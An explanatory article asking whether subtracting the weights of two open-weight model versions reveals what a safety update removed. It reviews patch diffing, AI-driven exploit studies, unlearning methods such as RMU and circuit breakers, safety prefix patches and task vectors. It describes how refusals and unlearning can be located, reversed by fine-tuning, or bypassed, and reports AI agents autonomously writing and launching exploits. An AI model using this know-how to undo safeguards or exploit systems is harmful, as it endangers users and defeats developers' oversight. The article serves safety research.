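# Can weight differences between model versions reveal the hazards a safety update fixed?

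## How software patches give away flaws, and what a model update consists of

Patch diffing means comparing a piece of software before and after a security fix to find the flaw that the fix removed. It works because a fix has to change something and both versions are usually public. It is useful to attackers because a fix never reaches all users at once. During the patch gap, the time between a vendor publishing a fix and users installing it, anyone who has worked out the flaw can attack machines that still run the old version.

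Developers of AI language models publish updates as well. Some release open-weight models, which let anyone download the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). They may later release a version trained to refuse, avoid or no longer know something they consider harmful. Anyone who kept the old version can then subtract its weights from the new ones. Researchers have several ways to interpret the difference, most of them built for other purposes. The idea that it might expose the hazard comes from software, where people have long compared versions of a program to find the flaw a patch fixed.

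### How a fix leads back to the flaw

An analyst starts with two builds of a program, the executable files from before and after the patch. A comparison tool turns both into readable instructions, splits them into functions (self-contained pieces of code) and pairs up the ones that match. Most functions usually match, so the analyst reads only the few that don't, looking for something that happens only in the new build. Very often this is a check that the program now makes on a value before using it. An input that would fail the check is a good candidate for an attack on the old build. The analyst constructs one and runs it on both builds. If only the old build crashes, the input has very probably hit the flaw that the vendor fixed.

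Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, used an example in 2008 that they had adapted from a real flaw in Internet Explorer. A program reads a number n from the user, adds 2 if n is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. It stores numbers in 32 bits, so anything past 4,294,967,295 wraps round to zero, like a car's odometer. For the three largest values of n the sum wraps. The program then reserves two bytes or none at all, and carries on as if it had billions. In outline, the two builds look like this:

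```
old build:   size = n + 2 or n + 3
             reserve(size)

new build:   size = n + 2 or n + 3
             if size > n:  reserve(size)
             otherwise:    stop with an error
```

An attacker who fed random numbers to the old build would need more than a billion tries, on average, to hit one of the three bad values. With both builds, the attacker only needs to find the new line, which shows where the flaw is. Negating the condition in that line gives a description of every input that triggers the flaw.

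Analysts already did this by hand in 2008, with comparison tools to help them. What Brumley and colleagues added, for the first time in the public literature as far as they knew, was a method that went from the two builds to a working attack automatically. They stated the problem exactly. Given a program P, its patched version P′ and a rule φ that labels any run of a program safe or unsafe, find an input x such that

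φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

Their system took the list of new checks from an off-the-shelf comparison tool. For each check, it wrote a logical formula that is true for exactly the inputs that reach the check and fail it, and passed the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. It then ran the solver's answer on the old build under a monitor. This last step also filtered out code changes that don't affect behavior. For example, if one build tests whether i is greater than 10 and the other tests whether i − 1 is greater than 9, the comparison tool reports a change, but both builds handle every input the same way.

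They tried it on five Microsoft programs with serious flaws and got an exploit (an input that uses the flaw) for every one. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five. The times below are their fastest.

| Flawed component | Comparing the builds | Making the exploit | First effect of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory routine used by Internet Explorer | 371.9 s | 5.7 s | Browser crashes |
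| Folder filter in a web server | 16.6 s | 11.6 s | Attacker reads protected files |
| Network group-messaging protocol | 157.1 s | 29.1 s | Whole system freezes |
| Graphics engine | 109 s | 10.3 s | Program crashes |
| PNG image reader | 27.1 s | 104.3 s | Program crashes |

Success depended on how the formula was built. Building it from one recorded run of the program was quick and worked in three of the five cases, but it could not work if that run could never trigger the new check. Building it from all the paths through chosen functions, without running the program, worked in two cases; in two others the solver ran out of memory. Combining the methods, with a recorded run up to the changed function and all the paths inside it, worked in four cases, including two where both methods had failed on their own.

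The method depended on the fix being an added check. If a vendor instead enlarges a block of memory so that long inputs fit, there is no new condition to negate, and Brumley and colleagues put such cases outside their scope. They still thought defenders should assume that attackers could turn a patch into an exploit, since generating one took minutes, while Windows Update at the time needed about 24 hours to reach 80% of the machines that asked for a patch. They suggested that vendors disguise what had changed, distribute patches encrypted and broadcast the short key once everyone had the file, or speed up distribution.

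Locating the change can be much harder than these examples suggest. Gardiner (2026), in *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff*, compared the software of a truck brake controller before and after a safety recall that covered an estimated 450,000 units. The bytes differed over large stretches of memory, because removing or altering a little code shifts everything stored after it. To find what the manufacturer had changed, Gardiner had to reconstruct how the chip lays out its memory and turn both versions back into instructions. A comparison can also reveal more than a vendor has announced. The recall notices described a safety defect in which electrical noise could knock the controller offline, but Gardiner found that the update had deleted code with several security flaws, including hardcoded secrets and a way for an attacker to run their own code by radio.

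### How fast it has become

Until recently, patch diffing was slow work for specialists, which gave users time to install the patch. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. (An "N-day" is a flaw that is public but that some users have not yet patched.) The researchers wanted to know how much of the delay between patch and attack language models remove.

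It tested models on 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. For each patch, the model got the published code change (without the maintainers' test for the bug), the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and one build from before the fix and one from after. The model had a command line and a text editor but no access to the internet or the security advisory. A crash counted only if it occurred in the old build and not in the new one, which is the same test a human analyst applies.

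Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced such a crash for 14 of the 18 patches. It produced the first in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11, and the older Opus 4.5 only 2. The models differed more at turning a crash into a working exploit, which is harder. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour, while Opus 4.8 wrote two. The fix behind that first exploit had been in Mozilla's public code repository for 18 days before it reached a release, and the median for the patches in the study was 19 days.

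The comparison is easy for Firefox because its source code is public, but the source code for Windows is not. For 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, Xiao and colleagues gave the models what an attacker would have on the day of release: the old and new builds, public debugging information, a rough machine reconstruction of the old build's source code, a function-by-function list of differences and Microsoft's short advisory. All 21 flaws were newer than the models' training data, so that data could not have described them. Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched system with 18 of the 21, within six hours and for about $2,200. For eight, it built a complete attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700. No other model completed one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos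 Preview triggered 13 of these.

These figures slightly overstate what an attacker could do, because the Firefox tests ran against the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other defenses, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict its public models. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, had neither advantage. The researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and attacked the whole browser. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read a file on the user's computer. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, using only information that was public when each came out. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The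 researchers told the model that the work was a security exercise, and none of the companies that served the model refused or blocked it.

Against the most recent versions of Firefox, though, the published fixes were not quite enough, because every attack also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's remaining protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, after Epoch AI reported it. The researchers also spent more than $100,000 preparing and testing the Firefox attacks, and about the same on Google's Chrome, where GLM 5.3 failed. Ament and colleagues don't conclude much from that failure, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might change the result.

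Criminals have automated the same steps. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report from the company's threat intelligence group, covers a system named exploit_agent that analysts found on an exposed server. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, then drafts an exploit and runs it without human direction. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. It is unclear how well the system works, partly because Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Many machine-made exploits also fail. After two patches to the web language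 PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them did not work (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

People can often use a public software patch to find the flaw it fixes, now within hours. To see what might carry over to language models, we need to know what a model file contains and how an update changes it.

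### What is inside a language model

The code that runs a language model is short, and for open-weight models it is usually public. Nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another is in its billions of weights. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

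Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the model can start its reply with only two words, "Sure", which has a score of 3, or "Sorry", which has a score of 1. The formula gives "Sure" a probability of 88%. If an update changes the scores to 1 for "Sure" and 4 for "Sorry", the probability of "Sorry" rises to 95%. Anyone who can run both versions can see this change without looking at the weights.

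The model turns text into scores through a series of layers, typically several dozen. It starts with a list of a few thousand numbers for each token. Each layer uses these lists to compute a correction, then adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. Both work mostly by multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers called weights.

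A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They depend on the text, whereas the weights stay the same. Someone comparing two versions can therefore subtract their weights without any text, but has to choose texts to compare their activations or answers. If none of those texts touches the subject of the update, the change may not show. Brumley and colleagues ran into a similar problem with programs, when the one run they had recorded could never trigger the new check.

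Training sets the weights in small steps. The model predicts the next token of some text, and the training procedure measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers first do this on a large collection of text, often trillions of tokens, and then continue on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set. This second stage is called fine-tuning. A narrow fine-tune covers a single subject or behavior.

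Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory. One method that uses less is to leave the original matrices unchanged and train a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") adapter, a small addition to some of them. For example, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. The adapter adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many as W. Their product BA is as large as W but can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions, so it is called a rank-8 update. Developers can merge the adapter into the original weights or publish it as a separate file, in which case the file contains the change itself.

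A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can replace a model overnight, and outsiders see only the model's answers. Once weights are released openly, the developer can't recall them, because copies of the earlier version stay on other people's computers and nobody has to install the update. The patch gap, which for software closes at least in principle as users update, may therefore never close for an open-weight model.

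### Safety updates and the weight difference

A safety update to a model is usually either refusal training or unlearning. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that developers consider harmful. Developers pair these requests with refusals and fine-tune the model to produce the refusals, or have it write several answers and reward the ones that decline. This is meant to change how the model responds to a request, and whatever it knew about the subject may still be in the weights. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. It commonly uses one collection of texts to forget and another to retain. Training makes the model worse at predicting the first collection, or scrambles its activations on it, while keeping performance on the second steady. Some developers use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, others to remove private or copyrighted text. How deeply either kind of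 training changes the weights is a separate question that has been studied extensively.

In both cases the developer ends up with a new set of matrices in the same shapes as the old ones. The weight difference, written ΔW ("delta W"), is what remains after subtracting the old from the new, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W(updated version) − W(earlier version)

Here is an invented case with a matrix of nine weights:

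```
   earlier version          updated version                ΔW

  0.5   -0.2    0.1        0.7   -0.2    0.5        0.2    0.0    0.4
  0.3    0.4   -0.6        0.3    0.4   -0.6        0.0    0.0    0.0
 -0.1    0.7    0.2       -0.2    0.7    0.0       -0.1    0.0   -0.2
```

For the activation (1, 0, 1), the earlier version of this matrix returns (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and the updated version returns (1.2, −0.3, −0.2). The difference between these outputs, (0.6, 0, −0.3), equals ΔW multiplied by the same activation. For the activation (0, 1, 0), both versions return (−0.2, 0.4, 0.7), so the update has no effect on this input.

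The reason is that this ΔW is the column (2, 0, −1) multiplied by the row (0.1, 0, 0.2). Multiplying the row entry by entry with the activation and adding up the results gives the strength of the change, which is 0.3 for the first input and 0 for the second. The update then adds the column, scaled by that strength, to the matrix's output. This is fairly close to the check in a software patch, with the row as a condition on the input and the column as the new response to it. Someone who had only ΔW could work out both.

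Real weight differences are much less tidy. A model with 8 billion weights has a couple of hundred large matrices, and full fine-tuning leaves few of their entries unchanged. The rows and columns have no names, so even a clean condition such as (0.1, 0, 0.2) is a pattern of numbers that someone still has to connect with a subject like nerve agents or a particular person's medical file. Each layer also works on the output of earlier layers, which have changed too. Gardiner faced a similar problem with the brake controller, where the differences were spread across the memory and meant little until he had turned them back into instructions. Good tools for doing this with program code have existed for a long time. There is no equivalent tool for weights, and the techniques that researchers have tried on ΔW are in effect attempts to build one.

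Subtracting one version's weights from the other's is useful only if both have the same layout and the updated version was made by further training the earlier one. If a developer trains a new model from scratch, it may store similar knowledge in quite different places, and the difference between the two files is nearly meaningless. Developers also seldom change only one thing. An update may improve a model's coding, politeness and Portuguese as well as its refusals, and ΔW combines all these changes.

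Model updates also differ from software patches in a more basic way. A bug is a mistake, and an analyst can recognize it when the old build crashes, but a safety update often suppresses an ability that works well. The closest equivalent to a crash is a prompt that the earlier version answers and the updated version declines. An analyst can find such prompts without studying the weights, by putting the same questions to both versions and comparing the answers. Any more sophisticated method has to outperform this behavioral baseline.

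The question is how much someone with both versions can learn by comparing them, whether they want to misuse what the developer removed or check the developer's account of it. At minimum, they might learn that something changed. They might also learn the subject of the update, which requests now trigger a refusal, or, hardest of all, the erased text or suppressed ability itself. For each of these, it matters whether comparing the weights reveals it more easily than questioning the model would.

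## What an outsider could gain by comparing two versions

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that knows how a magician called Odette makes a teapot vanish. The model declines to reveal the secret when asked outright, but if someone asks for a checklist for Odette's stagehands, it explains that the teapot drops through a trapdoor in the table. Odette complains, and the company releases an updated version that also refuses to write the checklist. The release notes mention only "various improvements".

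Someone who kept the earlier version and compares it with the updated one could learn about this at four levels:

| Level | What the outsider learns | In the invented update |
|---|---|---|
| Change | That something changed, and perhaps how much | The two files differ |
| Subject | Which subject or behavior the update concerns | It has to do with stage magic, perhaps with Odette |
| Trigger | Which inputs brought the hazard out | Requests for a stagehands' checklist |
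| Content | The suppressed text or ability itself | The table has a trapdoor |

The change level takes almost no effort to reach, since any computer can tell whether two files are identical. The content may be a fact, as here, or an ability such as writing exploits. An outsider has recovered an ability only once they have a model that can do the task. The levels don't have to come in order. For example, a method might recover a fragment of erased text without showing which prompts used to produce it. But an outsider who can run the earlier version and knows the trigger needs only one more prompt to get the content. If they know only the subject, they can ask about Odette in many different ways until something works.

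The outsider, whether an attacker or an auditor, has both sets of weights and a computer that can run them, but not the training data or the developer's internal notes.

Even people without the weights can sometimes identify the subject of a change by comparing the two versions' answers. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private, but *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes undocumented differences found between a stable and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. These habits show up across ordinary questions. A change that appears only when someone asks for a stagehands' checklist would be much easier to miss. The weights might help there, because subtracting one version's weights from the other's requires no prompts.

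### How far the comparison with software goes

Patch diffing is useful when somebody else is still running the old build, and much the same is true of comparing language models. Suppose a company uses the earlier version of a model to answer customers' emails, and a certain phrase in an email makes the model reveal other customers' details. The developer trains this flaw away and publishes the updated version. An outsider who works out the phrase by comparing the two versions can try it on every company that hasn't updated.

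Many copies of the earlier version may remain in use, since nobody has to install the update. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. If they have fine-tuned the earlier version, they may have to repeat that work on the updated one before they can switch.

The flaw may also exist in models the developer did not update. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe directly because their providers monitor use. A trigger found by comparing two open versions could therefore be worth trying on other models, though someone would have to test each one to know whether it works.

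The comparison with software is weaker when the hazard is something the model can do for its user. An attacker needs the target computer to be running the old build, but someone who wants Odette's secret only needs a copy of the earlier model, which they can run at home. Bengio and colleagues call open release irreversible for this reason. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but they can't remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

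So a person who has the earlier version and knows what they want from it gains little by studying ΔW, because they can ask that version directly. Losing the earlier version might not stop them. In a November 2025 update to the previous edition of the same report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

An outsider who has only the earlier version doesn't know what to ask it about. A large model covers more subjects than anyone can test, and the developer may have paid experts for months to discover that it gives unusually good help with one of them. If ΔW reveals that subject, an outsider who downloads both versions can learn it without repeating the search.

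Learning the subject of a safety update is more useful to an outsider when the subject is surprising. Outsiders can guess without comparing weights that developers worry about biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 update that three leading companies had reported adding safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make such a weapon. An outsider would learn more by discovering that an update concerned a particular laboratory step that outsiders had thought unimportant. With personal data, the subject itself may be sensitive, since it could reveal that a named person's medical file was in the training data and that someone had it removed.

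The earlier version may also be no substitute for the updated one because it was never good enough. Suppose the company had trained the updated model for several more months, so that it could invent new stage tricks, and had also taught it to decline to do so. The earlier version couldn't invent tricks at all. Such cases matter more as open-weight models improve, and in late 2025 Bengio and colleagues put the best of them less than a year behind the best closed ones. But weight comparison is hard here, because ΔW contains months of general improvement along with the suppression. The comparison mostly helps people who don't know what is hidden, since someone who already suspects that the ability is there can try to fine-tune the refusals away without the earlier version.

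### Is a hint enough?

In each of these cases, much depends on what an outsider can work out from knowing only the subject. For software, the subject alone may now be enough. The security expert Schneier (2026) writes in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that an AI agent can find a flaw from a mere rumor of it.

Schneier relies on *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, a post by Madhavapeddy (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist who maintains software for the programming language OCaml. He had received a private report of a path traversal flaw in a web library, which let a carefully written web address reach files outside the folder the server was supposed to share. Before studying the fix in detail, he asked AI models to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent had an exploit working on a local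 server in under a minute. He then posted the fix publicly for others to review. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests attempting the same kind of attack.

The ten-minute figure is weak evidence about rumors, because the fix was already public and whoever sent the requests could have read it. This looks like very fast patch diffing. The agent's success is better evidence, but Madhavapeddy already knew there was something to find, and he told the agent which code to read and what kind of mistake to look for, which is more detail than most rumors give.

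Hints have helped AI agents exploit software flaws in tests. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 test in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, and 7% when it didn't. The effect was smaller in *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which used 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of these tasks when it had only the application's address and 33.0% when it had more concrete hints, which could include the vulnerable pages and the type of each flaw. In separate tasks that required spreading through a company's internal network, hints raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

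Newer models will probably get better at finding flaws both with and without a hint. Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on Madhavapeddy's post, quotes the maintainer of the file-copying tool rclone, who said the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention. It seems unlikely that a rumor preceded each one. If agents can find flaws by searching everything, a hint mainly saves time and money.

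A hint might not be as useful for a model as it is for software, where it works partly because an agent can try many inputs and find out immediately whether one has succeeded. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,507 past software flaws for testing agents, also requires an input to crash the old build but not the new one, because agents sometimes trigger a different flaw from the one they were asked to reproduce.

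An outsider with two model versions and a subject could do something similar. For example, an agent could run the behavioral baseline on thousands of questions about stage magic. With so narrow a search, there is no obvious reason it would miss the stagehands' checklist. The argument from hints therefore probably applies to models at the trigger level, although all the measurements above come from software.

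Comparing versions works less well for hazardous content than for software flaws. A crash shows that a flaw is real, but a model's answer describing a hazard doesn't show that the hazard is real. The earlier version could have made the answer up, and a made-up answer would read just as well as a correct one. The updated version's refusal doesn't show that the answer was correct, since developers train models to decline requests whether or not the models would have answered them correctly. Exploit code can be easy to check by running it, but checking a chemical procedure would take a laboratory and the skill to use it, and a person with both may not have needed the model.

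### Safety updates that ship as a small file

So far the update has been a complete new set of weights, with the safety change mixed in with other changes. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose "safety policy patching", which sends customers only the safety change, as a small file that works with the model they already have.

The patch consists of 50 lists of numbers, like those that represent tokens inside the model, which the software places before every user prompt. They act like a hidden instruction but don't have to match real words. For Llama-2-7B, which uses 4,096 numbers per list, the patch contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. The file takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model.

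To make a patch, the researchers begin with the lists for an ordinary sentence, such as "You are a helpful assistant. Generate safe responses." They then adjust these numbers in two stages and leave the model's weights alone. In the first stage, they collect answers from a safer reference model and train the prefix until the original model imitates them. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a good one (g) from the reference model and a bad one (b) from the original. Training adjusts the prefix to make this quantity as small as possible:

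−log σ( β × [ log(p₁(g) / p₀(g)) − log(p₁(b) / p₀(b)) ] )

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that the model assigns to an answer with and without the prefix, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, usually 0.1 in these experiments. The quantity shrinks as the prefix makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The researchers need only the reference model's answers, so the reference model can be closed or from a different family. For Llama-2-7B, they used 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of computing on a graphics processor.

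Arif and colleagues compared the patch with a plain written instruction to be safe. The first two rows below show the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer out of 25. The last two show the share of 320 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Model and test | No patch | Written instruction | Patch | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, toxic text | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
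| Llama-3-8B, toxic text | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful requests | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma2-9B, harmful requests | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had first fine-tuned those models on ordinary instructions in a way that left them unusually compliant. The patches also made the models' text somewhat less fluent by the usual statistical measure, and they lowered the score of a third model, Aya-23-8B, on a broad knowledge test from 49.4% to 44.0%. Patches for different problems interfered with one another. In one experiment, a prefix trained only against toxic text lowered Llama-2-7B's toxic rate to 43%, but the rate climbed back to 85% after the researchers trained the same prefix against gender bias and then harmful requests.

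A patch like this is in some ways easier for an outsider to study than a weight difference, because it contains only the safety change and anyone with the model can switch it on and off. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from the prefix. An agent could run a large set of prompts with and without the prefix and look for the subjects where the answers differ most.

The prefix itself might also reveal the patch's subject. An outsider could check which words in the model's vocabulary have lists of numbers closest to the 50 lists in the patch. Arif and colleagues tested safety and fluency, but not whether the trained lists still resemble the sentence they started from. If they do, the sentences used in these experiments would reveal only that the patch was meant to make answers safe or unbiased. A vendor fixing one narrow problem might start from a more specific sentence, which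 would reveal more.

The patch doesn't protect the content, because the model's weights still contain it and a user who wants it back can leave out the prefix. Arif and colleagues list easy removal as an advantage, and it is one for a customer whose patch causes trouble. Their method suits customers who want the fix, such as the company answering emails. They suggest that a vendor could train and distribute a patch within hours of discovering a new attack. Customers who were slow to install it would then have the same problem as slow software users, since attackers could use the public file to work out where to look.

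## What safety training does to the weights

A safety update can suppress an ability or erase it, and ΔW should contain different information in each case. Suppose the company trains its model to refuse requests from Odette's stagehands, but information about the trapdoor remains in the updated weights. Subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, so the trapdoor needn't appear in ΔW. ΔW would still contain the change that makes the model recognize and decline such requests, which might lead an outsider to the subject or the trigger. If the company instead erases the information, only the earlier version contains it, so ΔW must include it in some form. A thorough removal could therefore leave more of the content in ΔW than refusal training does.

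Most unlearning seems to be closer to suppression than to removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels. At the first, the model still has the knowledge but stops expressing it. At the second, the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. At the third, neither the answers nor the activations contain any trace of it. The survey puts most methods that adjust weights by ordinary training steps at the first level and calls the third an open challenge. *SoK* (2025), an earlier survey, gives some reasons. True removal often requires changing every weight, which takes a lot of compute and can damage other abilities, and it is hard to guarantee that nothing is left.

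There is also evidence from inside the models. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which are trained during unlearning to suppress knowledge without removing it. They resemble the added check in a software patch, the kind of fix that Brumley and colleagues could exploit. In tests on invented authors, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning mostly suppressed the sentence pattern of the answer and left the author's name largely intact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for how knowledge can survive unlearning. Training can make the last step, which turns activations into words, insensitive to a fact. The answers then reveal almost nothing about the fact, but the activations before that step can still contain it.

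### Training a model to refuse

The simplest refusal training, on harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusts the weights to make this penalty small, averaged over all the pairs:

−log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. In the earlier example with two possible first words, the old model gave "Sorry" a probability of 12%, so the penalty was 2.1. At 95%, the penalty is 0.05.

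Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compare this with two other kinds of training that also use a bad answer to each request. One is preference training, with a formula much like the one Arif and colleagues used for their prefix. The other is a simple form of unlearning, which minimizes

−log p(good answer) + γ × log p(bad answer)

where γ sets how strongly training pushes the bad answer down.

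The choice of training method affects what an outsider could find in ΔW. A company that trains only on requests and refusals never has to show the model the hazard, so the training data can't put it into ΔW. The other two methods use bad answers, which may well describe the hazard, and training changes the weights in response to that text.

### Three ways to make a model unlearn

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes the first widely known attempt to make a language model forget a book series. The Microsoft researchers tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B. The obvious method, penalizing the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, can fail to remove what the model knows about them. When Harry introduces himself with "My name is", penalizing "Harry" mostly teaches the model to misunderstand "my name is". In a sentence about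 Harry's best friends, penalizing "Ron" just makes the model more likely to answer "Hermione".

Eldan and Russinovich therefore needed a replacement for each word, namely what a model that had never read the books would have predicted. They estimated this in two ways and combined them. For the first, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that its scores for Potter-related words rose, and then computed

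generic score = original score − α × max(0, copy's score − original score)

Suppose "Harry" has a score of 4 in the original and 6 in the copy, while "John" has 3 in both. With α set to 1, "Harry" falls to 2 and "John" stays at 3, so "John" becomes the prediction.

For the second, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, each with an ordinary substitute, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They swapped these into the text, recorded what the model predicted next, and trained it to make the same predictions on the original text. They wanted to break links such as the one between Harry Potter and magic without making the model forget the words themselves.

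After 120 steps of fine-tuning, the probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" had dropped from 22% to zero. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described a British actor, writer and director. The fine-tuning took about one hour on a graphics processor, compared with 184,000 hours for the original training, and scores on common tests barely changed. However, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model still produced facts about the books in a later check.

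Another method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on activations instead of words. It grew out of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and it is still among the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). As *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) writes it out, RMU minimizes the sum of two averages:

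average over text to forget of ‖h_new − c·u‖²
+ α × average over text to retain of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations at one chosen layer before and during unlearning, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. The vector u is a random direction fixed at the start, c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α balances the two terms. The first term drives the activations for every hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for all other text where they were.

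The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* used a different target. The researchers gave the model one prompt that called it a novice in a subject such as penetration testing and another that called it an expert, and took the difference between the activations. Training then pushed the activations for hazardous text in that direction. An outsider who recovered the direction might have been able to match it to the subject, because the prompts named the subject. RMU's direction is random, as *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out, so knowing it reveals nothing about the subject. In the earlier nine-weight example, this direction is the column. The row, which determines which inputs set off the change, still has to respond to hazardous text.

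In the first version, the researchers measured activations at one layer and changed only that layer and the two before it. ΔW is therefore zero in all the other layers, so anyone who subtracts the two models can easily find where the change was made. The unchanged layers also still contain whatever they stored about the subject.

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extend the same idea. Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training teaches a model to enter a refusing state but leaves the harmful states reachable if something gets past it. Their method changes the harmful states. For text in which a model gives a harmful answer, it minimizes

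max(0, cosine of the angle between h_old and h_new)

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old activations were (3, 4), either (−4, 3) or (4, −3) would bring the penalty to zero. The activations have no common target, so those for different harmful texts can end up in different places. A second term, as in RMU, keeps the activations for harmless text close to the original ones, and training gradually gives it more weight.

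The researchers trained the change as LoRA adapters on two models that had already been trained to refuse harmful requests. Averaged over ten test conditions, Mistral-7B went from answering 76.7% of harmful requests to 9.8%, and Llama-3-8B went from 38.1% to 3.8%. Mistral's score on a conversation test fell from 7.60 to 7.53.

Zou and colleagues found it practical to leave harmful requests out of the training examples and keep only the harmful answers, because a model that had learned to refuse might otherwise never reach the states they wanted to change. Their update therefore trains the model to respond to the hazardous text itself. If an outsider could work out which inputs trigger that response, those inputs might resemble the hazardous text more than a user's question.

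Safeguards trained into the weights tend to be easy to undo. *LSSF* (2026) describes removing them as much easier than adding them, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls RMU's changes easily reversible.

### Adding and subtracting weight differences

Eldan and Russinovich subtracted one model's scores from another's. The same can be done with weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated all of a model's weights as one long list, θ, and defined a task vector as

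τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

They then made new models by adding a multiple of this vector to a model with the same layout:

θ(new) = θ + λτ

The number λ scales the change τ that is added to the original weights. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The ΔW of a safety update, with all its matrices joined into one vector, is also a task vector.

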